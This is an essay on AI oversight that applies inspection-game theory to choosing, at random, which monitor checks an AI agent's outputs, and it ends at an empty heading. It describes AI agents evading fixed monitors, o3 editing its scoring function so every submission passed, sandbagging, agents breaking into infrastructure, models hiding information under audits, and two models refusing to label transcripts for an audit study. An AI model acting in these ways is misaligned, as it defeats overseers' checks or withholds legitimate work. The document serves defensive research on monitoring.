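# Randomizing which AI monitor checks which output

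## Monitors, strategic outputs and what can be randomized

Many companies now run AI systems as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. A monitor is an AI model, a simpler classifier or a person that examines an agent's output and may flag it. The overseer is the person or organisation that decides which monitor, if any, checks each output. An overseer with several monitors can assign them by a fixed rule, or it can draw one at random for each output so that nobody, including the AI, knows beforehand which monitor will check it.

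A software company might use an AI agent that writes 4,000 code changes a day. No team of engineers will read them all, so the company has one AI model check every change, using the same instructions each day. The model flags changes that look like cheating, sabotage or carelessness. Engineers review the flagged changes, and the rest go into the product.

That monitor will catch some kinds of violations better than others, and may flag nearly all of one kind and hardly any of another. As long as violations occur the way typing errors do, regardless of who is checking, the company can plan around the monitor's average detection rate. That average becomes a poor guide if violations shift toward the kinds the monitor misses. A fixed, known monitor makes this shift easier because its weak spots stay the same. Whatever got through once will probably get through again, and the agent makes 4,000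 attempts a day.

The drift can happen without the AI plotting. Suppose the company also trains the agent and rewards code changes that pass the monitor. Early in training, the agent takes two kinds of shortcut about equally often, and the monitor recognises one kind but mostly passes the other. Each training update shifts the agent slightly toward the shortcut that passes, until it rarely takes the other. The reward alone can cause this, even if the agent knows nothing about the monitor. Engineers apply the same pressure more weakly when they compare several versions of an agent and keep the one with the fewest flags. Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training and model selection mostly prevents this kind of drift, but an agent could still work out from its surroundings which check to expect.

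There is some evidence for both routes. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describes joint work with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It found that models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on. For the deliberate route, the economists Gans and Holden discuss the agents that broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026. They write of these agents in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026) that "a grader fixed in advance was worth learning about".

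Here, a strategic AI is one that behaves as if it chose its outputs with the expected check in mind, whether because it reasons about the check or because training selected for that behavior. Adaptive evasion is the resulting change in outputs in response to information about the monitor, picked up by the AI or through training, so that violations pass unflagged. An overseer often can't tell whether reasoning or training produced the change. The cause matters less for choosing monitors, since the violations end up in the same weak spots either way, but it affects how quickly the AI adapts. Selection by training needs many rounds, while an agent that reasons about its monitor could adjust within a single task.

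### How developers monitor agents in late 2026

The arrangement at the imaginary software company is close to normal practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published several documents on the state of monitoring on 2 December 2026. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. Monitors read the agent's actions, the reasoning text in which it plans them, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

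Taylor and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it when it does something undesirable. AISI's pre-release tests indicate that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. Choosing randomly among monitors that all read the same reasoning text gains little if that text stops being informative, even though weaker monitors make it more tempting to rely on surprise.

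*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a post from Apollo Research, describes AI monitors as the main oversight of agents that developers deploy internally, and notes that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. The post proposes claims that independent evaluators could test from inside a developer. One is that monitors run in every internal setting where agents work. Another is that monitors would detect an AI operating within the company but outside its controls. A third is that the monitors themselves are trustworthy, which can't be assumed when monitor and agent come from the same family of models and may make correlated errors.

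Much of this monitoring happens after the fact. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the usual sequence, in which a separate model reads the transcript after an agent has acted and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge the flagged cases and decide on a response. Other monitors work in real time. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes Anthropic's "auto mode", which decides whether a coding agent's next action should go ahead. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by human responders: probes on the model's internal activations, a model that reviews, an agent that investigates and a further stage of automated investigation.

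It is harder to tell from outside how well these systems work. Both OpenAI and Anthropic test their offline monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. To choose sensibly among monitors, an overseer needs more detailed figures, broken down by monitor and by kind of violation.

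### What AI auditors catch, and what they flag by mistake

A monitor's detection rate is the probability that it flags a given kind of violation, so a monitor that flags 80 of every 100 sabotaged code changes has a detection rate of 80% for sabotage. Its false-positive rate is the probability that it flags an acceptable output. If it flags 5 of every 100 harmless changes, that rate is 5%. The two rates usually rise and fall together, because most monitors can produce a suspicion score, and an overseer who lowers the score needed for a flag will catch more violations but also raise more false alarms.

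Estimating either number requires labelled examples. For example, AISI built a monitor to find models cheating in its evaluations. Staff revised it several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cheating examples that people had identified by hand to see how many it missed. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

The most useful recent measurements come from *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), which tested AI models as auditors of other models' work. The transcripts it used came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and record frontier models working on benchmark tasks. In October 2025, METR had human reviewers label a subset of them for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson gave the transcripts to GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had already tested, and to the newer GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Fable 5 and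 Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson did not change the prompt in response, because they wanted to keep the comparison with METR's study fair. Refusals matter when choosing a set of monitors, because a model that refuses to check an output can't detect misbehaviour in it.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking (attempts to cheat on the task to get the score) and around 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and between 71% and 81% for sandbagging. Some of the reward hacking was easy to spot. In one case, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that scored its work so that every submission passed, and described the change explicitly in its reasoning.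 Every auditor agreed with the human reviewers on that case, but the auditors missed some trickier ones.

False alarms are the larger problem in daily use. If 1% of the software company's 4,000 daily changes contain violations, a monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 32 of the 40 violations and misses 8. It also flags 198 of the 3,960 acceptable changes, so engineers read about six harmless changes for every violation caught. If violations are four times as common, the monitor catches 128 of 160 and raises 192 false alarms, or three for every two catches, which happens to be the ratio that OpenTools reports from the study (3,000 to 2,000). The number of false alarms per catch therefore rises as the agent commits fewer violations.

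Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they could test don't look feasible where an overseer must catch nearly every violation, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. That seems right for the transcripts they had. The detection rates probably overstate how well the auditors would catch a strategic AI, because the agents in those transcripts had not spent months being monitored by one particular auditor. The sandbagging cases are also mostly artificial, since researchers typically instructed a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. A detection rate measured on such a collection is an average over the violations in it, and adaptive evasion changes the mix of violations.

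Individual auditors also have their own failings. When METR used AI to investigate the July incident, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An overseer who chooses at random between Sol and another model can make it hard to know which model's errors to count on, but this achieves very little if both models err in the same way.

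### Three things an overseer can draw at random

The draw is the random choice of whether an output is checked and which monitor checks it. An overseer can also randomize the criteria the monitor applies. People often call all of these "random audits", although they address different problems.

An overseer can randomize whether an output gets checked. The software company might randomly pick 400 of its 4,000 daily changes for senior engineers to review. Checking only a sample saves money, since even AI readers are expensive at scale. METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use for an investigation that covered about 1,300 very long transcripts and some 1.2 million file fragments. If an overseer can't afford to check everything, random selection at least keeps the AI from knowing which outputs will go unread.

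*Which monitor reads the change.* Every change may be read, but the monitor that reads it is drawn at random from a monitor pool, the set of monitors available for the job. This addresses the weak spots of individual monitors. A violation that one monitor nearly always passes becomes risky to attempt if the change might go to another monitor that would flag it. Drawing at random need not cost more than a fixed assignment if the monitors cost the same to run, but it requires a second monitor that is good at something the first is bad at.

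*Which criteria apply.* One model can work under different instructions, with different thresholds for flagging. In its work on monitoring prompts, Apollo Research has the monitor score an agent's whole run for severity from 1 to 10, rather than give yes-or-no answers in real time. The same model could do both, and it would be surprising if the two set-ups missed exactly the same violations.

The choice of monitor is the main subject here, and the other two draws can be treated as versions of it. Leaving an output unchecked is equivalent to assigning it to a monitor with a detection rate of zero. A model that has different detection rates under two sets of instructions counts as two monitors in the calculations. Varying the criteria is therefore an easy way to enlarge the pool, but probably less effective than adding a model from another developer, because changing a model's prompt doesn't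 remove its underlying weaknesses.

### Mixed strategies, equilibrium and commitment

Such draws are studied in game theory, where the standard small example is matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal it. Even takes both pennies if they match, and Odd takes both if they differ. The overseer is roughly in Even's position, since it wants the monitor to match the violation, and a strategic AI is roughly in Odd's.

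If Even always plays heads, Odd can win every round by playing tails. Suppose Even instead plays heads with probability *p*. Odd then gains an average of 1 − 2*p* per round by playing heads and 2*p* − 1 by playing tails. Unless *p* is one half, one of these is positive, and Odd can come out ahead on average by playing that side. If *p* is one half, both are zero, so Odd can only break even on average, however well Odd knows Even's habits. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities, as Even does here, is called a mixed strategy.

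An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, both players showing heads is not an equilibrium, because Odd would rather switch to tails. The only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. Real monitors are less symmetrical. One may be better than another at nearly everything, and a "match" only raises the chance of a flag, so there is no reason to expect that an overseer should split its outputs evenly between monitors.

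In matching pennies, both players also choose secretly and at the same time. An overseer can instead fix the probabilities in advance, announce them, and keep each individual draw secret. This is called commitment. A tax office commits in this sense if it declares that it will audit one return in fifty, chosen by lot, and does so even in a year when almost everyone seems honest. Without the commitment, the office would be tempted to save money in such a year by auditing less, and taxpayers who foresaw this would have less reason to be honest. In Gans and Holden's model, the AI provider commits to a lottery over evaluators, and the agent knows the odds when it decides what to do.

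## How often to check: the basic inspection game

In the simplest case there is only one monitor, so the overseer can randomize only whether to check an output. The AI chooses whether to comply or violate. Game theorists call this an inspection game. They developed it for arms control in the 1960s and have since applied it to tax audits, fare dodging and pollution.

The game has five parameters. The AI gains *g* from an undetected violation. If the monitor catches the violation, the AI loses *L* and does not gain *g*. Complying gives the AI a payoff of zero. Each check lowers the overseer's payoff by *c* and catches a violation with probability *d*, the monitor's detection rate. Each catch prevents harm *h*. For now, we assume the monitor raises no false alarms.

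What an AI gains or loses depends on the setting. In training, *g* could be the extra reward from a shortcut and *L* the penalty when a grader spots it. For a deployed agent that reasons about its situation, *L* might be retraining or the loss of its tools. Nobody can measure these values in a real system, so the values here are illustrative: *g* = 1, *L* = 9, *d* = 0.5, *c* = 1 and *h* = 100.

### Finding the equilibrium

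If the overseer checks each output with probability *p*, the monitor catches a violation with probability *pd*. A violation is therefore worth, on average,

(1 − *pd*)*g* − *pdL* = *g* − *pd*(*g* + *L*).

The AI does better to violate if this is positive and to comply if it is negative. It comes to zero when

*p* = *g* / (*d*(*g* + *L*)) = 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 20%.

The overseer has a similar sum to do. If the AI violates with probability *q*, a check averts *qdh* of harm on average and costs *c*, so it pays for itself only if *q* is above

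*q* = *c* / (*dh*) = 1 / (0.5 × 100) = 2%.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the overseer never checks, the AI always violates, and each check would then avert 50 units of harm at a cost of one unit. If the overseer checks everything, the AI complies and the checks are wasted money. In the only equilibrium, the overseer checks 20% of outputs and the AI violates in 2% of all outputs.

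At a checking rate of 20%, the AI gets zero on average whatever it does, so the 2% violation rate comes entirely from the overseer's payoffs. If the AI violated 5% of the time, each check would avert 2.5 units of harm on average and use one unit of resources, so the overseer would want to check everything. At 1%, each check would avert only half a unit, and the overseer would want to stop checking.

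At the software company with 4,000 code changes a day, the equilibrium is 800 checks and 80 violations a day. The monitor catches 8 violations and misses the other 72. The checks cost 800 units and the missed violations do 7,200 units of harm, for a total loss of 8,000. With no checks, the same 80 violations would also do 8,000 units of harm, so on these numbers the only benefit of monitoring is that it deters the AI from violating more often.

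### The paradox of penalties

The obvious remedy is a harsher penalty. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled a criminal as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In this model, a government can deter crime by raising either the punishment or the chance of getting caught, and raising fines is usually cheaper than hiring police.

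In the inspection game, though, raising *L* doesn't reduce violations. If *L* rises from 9 to 19, the equilibrium checking rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the violation rate stays at 2% because *L* does not appear in the formula for *q*. The company now makes 400 checks and catches 4 of the 80 violations. The 76 it misses do 7,600 units of harm, and the checks add 400, so the total is again 8,000.

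The harsher penalty makes the AI more cautious at first. But with fewer violations to find, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the overseer checks less often until violating is as attractive as it was before. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, drew this conclusion about crime and policing, and later writers call it the paradox of penalties. He attributes the usual intuition to the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" of treating a game against an opponent as if it were a decision about the weather. Unlike the weather, police can respond to what drivers do, and may well patrol less once drivers slow down.

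The same reasoning implies that the overseer's costs do affect violations. Halving the cost of a check would halve the violation rate, from 2% to 1%. At the original cost, a monitor with a detection rate of 80% would lower the violation rate to 1.25% and would need to check only 12.5% of outputs. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this pattern, where each side's incentives change only what the other side does, the "strategic incentive effect".

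### Do people and AI models behave this way?

Rauhut designed a laboratory experiment to test the paradox (*Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, 2009). Rauhut and Junker analysed two such experiments with 196 participants in Leipzig (*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, 2009). Participants first earned money in a quiz. Then, in each of 30 rounds, the computer grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. The potential thieves could steal from each other, and each inspector could pay to check on one of them.

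A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the fine for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it found a theft. In equilibrium, the higher fine should reduce inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%. Inspections fell by less than that, and thefts fell too. The fine affected thefts more strongly than inspections. One experiment started with the low fine and the other with the high one, so the result isn't simply due to participants changing as the session went on.

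*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models AI oversight as a game between a solver and an auditor, sums up the laboratory literature in the same way. Higher punishment reduces inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders respond to it more than the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker think punishment works because people are not fully rational. When the fine for theft was high, inspectors kept inspecting more often than was worthwhile for them, so thieves could expect to lose by stealing.

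An AI in training gets far more practice than fifteen rounds at each level of punishment, but more practice does not necessarily lead to the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. In smaller populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and a high penalty makes crime more likely to be the one that disappears. A penalty barely above the gain from crime also works well, and crime is most likely to take over at penalties in between.

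It's not clear how much of this carries over to AI. In the simulation, nobody ever tries a strategy that has died out, but an AI in training usually keeps trying new things. The cycles seem more relevant, because an overseer could produce them just by cutting checks whenever few violations turn up and adding them back after a bad month.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also provides some direct evidence on language models. In its experiment, models read how an audit would work and then chose from a menu of reports, some truthful and some not. When the menu listed the expected payoff of each report, the models nearly always chose the best one, hiding information under an audit rule that rewarded hiding and telling the truth under a rule that did not depend on what they reported. When they had to work out the payoffs from the rule alone, they chose the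 truthful report much less often, even where it had the highest payoff. These models evidently responded to incentives but did not reliably work them out, so an overseer shouldn't expect a published checking rate to deter every AI that reads it. A model that learns the payoffs through training, however, doesn't need to calculate them.

### What commitment changes

The paradox depends on the overseer cutting back. An overseer who commits to a rate can avoid it.

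Suppose the company announces that it will check 21% of changes, chosen at random, and sticks to this rate whatever it finds. A violation is now worth 1 − 0.21 × 0.5 × 10 = −0.05 to the AI, and compliance is worth zero, so the AI's best reply is to comply. The company runs 840 checks a day and has no violations. Its total cost falls from 8,000 units to 840, though it checks only slightly more often than before.

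Michael Maschler made this point about arms inspectors in 1966, and game theorists call the arrangement inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a general proof. Strictly speaking, a rate of exactly 20% is enough. The AI is then indifferent between complying and not complying, but it complies in the only equilibrium of the game with commitment, because the overseer could otherwise raise the rate slightly and make compliance strictly better. The AI is no worse off than without commitment, and the overseer gets the whole benefit of committing.

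Like the tax office in an honest year, the company will find it hard to keep its promise to inspect when it spends 840 units a day on checks that find nothing. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) states that, without commitment, a promise to inspect some of the time is credible only if the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. In the company's case, this condition brings back the 2% violation rate. Maschler proposed letting a roulette wheel decide whether to inspect, with odds that the other side can verify. A company could also write the inspection rate into a contract or let an outside body run the draw.

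A committed overseer also has to know roughly what rate is enough, and checking too little does much more harm than checking too much. If the monitor's actual detection rate is 25% rather than 50%, the AI gains from violating at a checking rate of 21%. In the model it then violates every time, and about 3,790 violations a day get past the checks, doing 379,000 units of harm. A checking rate of 41% would have deterred it for 1,640 units. Real agents probably wouldn't all switch at the same point, but these figures still support a generous margin, especially as overseers tend to measure detection rates on violations that weren't designed to evade the monitor.

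Commitment also makes penalties useful again. With *L* = 19, the company needs to check only a little over 10% of changes, and with *L* = 99 only a little over 2%. Becker's argument would favour *L* = 99, since a rare check with a severe penalty deters as well as a frequent check with a mild one and costs a tenth as much.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this trade-off in AI training. They trained small language models to score well with a reward model, an AI that grades answers and can be fooled. Random audits replaced its score with a more reliable one and subtracted a fine if the original score had been much too high. Wang and colleagues varied the audit probability while keeping the expected fine (the probability times the size of the fine) the same. Raising the probability from 2% to 20% increased the rate at which AI judges preferred the trained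 model's answers by about 4 percentage points, and rare, severe audits were barely better than none. Becker's model implies that audit frequency should make no difference when the expected fine is the same.

One likely reason is that an AI in training learns about audits by experiencing them, and at a 2% rate only about ten of the 512 answers in each training step are audited. The comparison also slightly favours frequent audits because each one supplies a better score as well as a possible fine, so more audits mean better feedback even for answers that incur no fine. Still, an overseer who trains an AI under random checks shouldn't count on a very large penalty to make up for a very low checking rate. The case for rare checks is stronger with an agent that understands the odds of a check without having to experience checks.

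### Train tickets and tax returns

Munich's public transport offers a rough test of the equilibrium formula. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models a passenger who either pays the fare or risks a fine. In equilibrium, the chance of an inspection is the fare divided by the fine, and income from fines should equal the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus reports that the actual figures came close to the first prediction. The second failed, since the city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost.

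Avenhaus suggests that the inspections weren't purely random. People who regularly travelled without a ticket often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could check them. The inspectors also didn't account enough for differences in when and how often passengers travelled. So the average inspection rate could be about right while the passengers most likely to cheat were checked much less often.

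Field experiments on audits give clearer evidence, because the authority can assign the threat of a check at random. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said there was a 50% chance of one.

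Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income that employers, banks and others reported directly to the tax authority. Evasion was substantial for self-reported income and already close to zero for the rest.

The inspection game explains this difference quite well. The authority can compare every return with what an employer has reported, so *p* and *d* are already close to one for wages, and a further audit adds nothing. For self-reported income, a real audit may be the only way to find a false figure. The letters are also closer to the game with commitment than to the equilibrium without it, because the authority set the chance of an audit and announced it, rather than adjusting it to the amount of evasion. But the experiment can't show that people weighed the odds of an audit, since an official letter might make someone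 more careful whatever odds it gives.

### When the overseer has a fixed number of checks

So far we have assumed that the overseer can check any share of outputs indefinitely. Arms inspectors usually had a fixed number of visits per year, and the country under inspection could count them. In 1962 Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, analysed how an inspector should spread a few inspections over a longer series of periods. In 1966 Maschler added the possibility that the inspector commits to a strategy in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field that grew out of this work.

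Von Stengel's version allows for several violations with different rewards. With three periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/3 in the second period and 1 in the third. The overall probabilities of inspection in the three periods are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The last period gets more weight because the other side can violate safely once the inspector has used the inspection.

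The best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the other side intends or how many have already succeeded. This is useful because an overseer rarely learns what was in the outputs it didn't check. The result requires strong assumptions: an inspection always finds a violation in progress, the game ends when it does, and the penalty is proportional to what the violation would have gained. Von Stengel proves that the result fails without the last assumption.

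If the inspector commits to these same probabilities, the other side complies for as long as any inspections remain. Once they run out, it violates at every opportunity until it has carried out all its intended violations. This is a good reason to avoid a visible quota. If the software company makes exactly 800 checks a day and the agent can tell when the last one has happened, it can safely sabotage every later change that day. If the company instead checks each change with an independent 20% probability, the checks never run out. The daily number of checks would vary, mostly between 750 and 850, but this is a small drawback.

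### When no checking rate is enough

Even checking everything may not deter the AI. With *p* = 1, a violation is worth *g* − *d*(*g* + *L*), which is still positive if

*d* < *g* / (*g* + *L*).

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 10%. Avenhaus derives the same condition for a state that might break an arms treaty. The table gives the share of outputs that the overseer must check to make the AI indifferent. Checking a slightly higher share deters the AI, unless the share is already 100%.

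| Detection rate | Loss of 9 if caught | Loss of 19 if caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 25% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | No rate is enough | 100% |

A harsher penalty helps here even without commitment, because it can give checks some effect where they would otherwise have none. But an AI with little to lose is very hard to deter. If it expects its operators to replace it next week anyway, *L* might be no more than 1, and a monitor with a 50% detection rate would then have to check every output just to make the AI indifferent.

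False alarms make deterrence harder, because an AI that may be penalized even if it complies has less reason to comply. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable outputs it checks, and the overseer treats those flags like real catches, the required checking rate in the main example rises from 20% to about 22%. The lowest detection rate that can deter the AI rises from 10% to 14.5%. Human review of flagged outputs would reverse most of these increases, but it would take up reviewers' time.

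Checks can be worthwhile even when they don't deter violations. If an AI always violates and each check has a 5% chance of catching it, a check averts 5 units of harm on average and costs one unit. The overseer should therefore check every output, but 95% of the violations will still get through.

Such low detection rates are probably more common than averages suggest. A monitor that catches half of all violations in a test set may catch only 5% of the kind a strategic AI would choose, and fewer still if the AI can alter the evidence. Running the same monitor more often would not stop the AI, so the overseer needs another monitor that catches more of these violations.

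## Which monitor to assign: when mixing beats the best single monitor

Suppose the software company has two monitors, A and B, that cost the same to run, and that its AI can commit two kinds of violation. Violation 1 might be rigging a test, and violation 2 might be leaving a security hole in the code. The table gives the detection rates.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violation 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
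| Violation 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If A checks every change, a strategic AI commits violation 2, and the company catches 20% of its violations. If B checks every change, the AI switches to violation 1, and the company catches 30%. These are the two fixed assignments' guaranteed detection rates, meaning their rates against the violation that suits the AI best. Always using B is therefore the better fixed assignment.

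Now suppose the company draws a monitor afresh for each change, picking A with probability *x* and B otherwise. The AI knows *x* but can't learn the draw in advance. The detection rates become

violation 1: 0.9*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) = 0.3 + 0.6*x*

violation 2: 0.2*x* + 0.8(1 − *x*) = 0.8 − 0.6*x*.

Drawing A more often raises the rate for violation 1 and lowers the rate for violation 2, so the lower rate is highest when the two are equal, at *x* = 5/12. The company now catches 55% of violations whichever kind the AI chooses, and it still runs only one monitor per change.

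No other draw guarantees a higher catch rate. If the AI commits each kind of violation half the time, A catches (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 55% of violations and B catches (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 55%, so the company catches 55% however it draws between them.

With more monitors and more kinds of violation, the overseer can find the best draw by linear programming, which standard software does quickly even for large tables. Write *d*<sub>ij</sub> for the rate at which monitor *j* catches violation *i*, and *x*<sub>j</sub> for the probability of drawing monitor *j*. The programme is to make *v* as large as possible, subject to

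Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>*d*<sub>ij</sub> ≥ *v* for every violation *i*, with every *x*<sub>j</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> = 1.

The largest possible *v* is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the other side always has a mixed strategy that prevents the overseer from getting more than this value, as the half-and-half strategy does here.

The guaranteed detection rate replaces *d* in the inspection game. If the AI gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 9 from a detected one, a company that uses only B has to check 1/(0.3 × 10) = 33% of changes to make the AI indifferent. If the company draws the monitor at random, it has to check only 1/(0.55 × 10) = 18%. On 4,000 changes a day, that is about 730 checks instead of 1,330.

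This calculation assumes both violations are equally attractive to the AI. If they aren't, the overseer should put the AI's expected payoffs in the table instead of detection rates. The effect can be small. For example, if the AI gained 2 instead of 1 from violation 2, and the company checked every change, A's share of the draws would fall only from 42% to 38%.

### When a draw beats the best single monitor

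Mixing helps only if no single monitor attains the value of the game. To check this, an overseer can take the best single monitor and find the violation it catches least often. If another monitor catches that violation more often, giving that other monitor a small share of the draws raises the lowest detection rate. B is weakest on violation 1, which A catches three times as often, so some draws should go to A.

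Sometimes several violations tie for the best single monitor's lowest detection rate. Mixing then helps only if another monitor, or a mix of the others, detects every one of those violations at a higher rate. Otherwise, giving the other monitors a share of the draws won't help, however large or small the share, because detection rates change in proportion to the shares.

Mixing two monitors may not help even if each is better than the other at catching one violation. Suppose A catches violation 1 at a rate of 0.9 and violation 2 at 0.5, while B catches them at 0.6 and 0.55. Both catch violation 2 less often, so the company should always use B, which is better at catching it. Violations that every monitor tends to miss likewise limit what any random choice among monitors can achieve.

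A single monitor that catches both types of violation well can also make the draw pointless. If the company bought a third monitor that caught 60% of each type, always using it would guarantee a 60% catch rate, and any draw that sometimes picked A or B would guarantee less.

In the original example, the company doesn't need to get the probabilities exactly right, which helps because the detection rates are only estimates. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin guarantees a detection rate of 0.50, and giving A any share below 5/6 beats always using B.

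If the AI turns out not to be strategic, the draw catches fewer violations than the best single monitor would. If 90% of violations were of kind 1 whichever monitor was checking, always using A would catch 83% of all violations, while the draw would catch 55%.

### Running both monitors

The company could also run both monitors on every change and send the change to an engineer if either monitor flags it. If their errors are independent, violation 1 gets past both with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and violation 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the detection rate is at least 0.84. Running both costs twice as much, but a company that can afford it should probably do so.

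The company can run both monitors on a random half of the changes for the cost of running one monitor on every change. This guarantees 0.42, less than the 0.55 from drawing one monitor at random for each change.

This holds whatever the particular numbers are. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound). Running both monitors therefore catches a violation with probability at most *d*<sub>A</sub> + *d*<sub>B</sub>, and running both on half of the changes catches it with probability at most half of that. Tossing a fair coin between A and B catches it with probability exactly (*d*<sub>A</sub> + *d*<sub>B</sub>)/2. The coin is therefore at least as good as running both on half of the changes, against every kind of violation, and the best draw guarantees at least as much as the coin.

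The same proof works for larger pools and more complicated rules. Suppose a rule runs the set of monitors *S* with probability *q*<sub>S</sub>. Let *x*<sub>j</sub> be the total probability that monitor *j* runs, alone or with others. By the union bound, the rule catches violation *i* with probability at most

Σ<sub>S</sub> *q*<sub>S</sub> Σ<sub>j∈S</sub> *d*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>*d*<sub>ij</sub>.

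If the *x*<sub>j</sub> add up to one or less, the overseer can instead draw a single monitor with these probabilities, or none with the remaining probability. Every monitor runs as often as before, so the cost is the same, and the detection rate is exactly the sum on the right. Running monitors together is wasteful on a tight budget because a second flag on the same violation adds nothing.

This result holds whether or not A and B are independent. Running both on every change would guarantee 0.80 if their catches overlapped as much as possible, and 1.00 if they overlapped as little as possible. Running both on only half of the changes would guarantee between 0.40 and 0.50, which is never more than the coin guarantees.

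The result depends on the budget. If the company can pay for an average of 1.5 runs per change, drawing one monitor per change leaves money unspent. If the monitors' errors are independent, the best plan is to run both monitors on a random half of the changes and draw one for each of the rest, picking A about a third of the time. This guarantees 0.72.

### Counting false alarms

The union bound also applies to false alarms, where it is a reason to run the monitors together. Suppose A and B each have a 5% false-positive rate, and their false alarms are independent.

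| Arrangement | Monitor runs per change | Guaranteed detection rate | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 1 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Always B | 1 | 0.30 | 5% |
| Both on a random half | 1 | 0.42 | 4.9% |
| Fair coin between A and B | 1 | 0.50 | 5% |
| A with probability 5/12, otherwise B | 1 | 0.55 | 5% |
| Both on every change | 2 | 0.84 | 9.75% |

The draw produces very slightly more false alarms than running both monitors on half of the changes. The difference would be larger if A and B tended to flag the same harmless changes. If they always did, running both on half would have a false-positive rate of only 2.5%. To match that rate, the company would have to skip the draw for half of the changes, and the guaranteed detection rate would fall to 0.275. So a draw makes good use of a limited budget for running monitors, but it may be a poor choice if the company is mainly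 short of engineers to read the flags.

Running both monitors on every change requires many more engineers, because false alarms rise from 198 to 386 a day if 1% of changes contain violations. The company could raise both monitors' thresholds until the combined false alarm rate was back at 5%, but they would then catch fewer violations. If its engineers are already busy, the second run therefore helps the company less than the gap between 0.84 and 0.55 suggests.

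If the monitors have different false-positive rates, the overseer can add a limit on the average rate to the linear programme. Suppose A's rate were 2% and B's 8%. Drawing A with probability 5/12 would then wrongly flag 5.5% of acceptable changes. A limit of 5% would require the company to draw A at least half the time, which lowers the guaranteed detection rate from 0.55 to 0.50. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) takes a similar approach to problems such as intrusion detection. It separates what a system learns about attackers from the decisions it makes, so that the decisions can be random and respect operational limits.

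### Theorems on randomized classifiers

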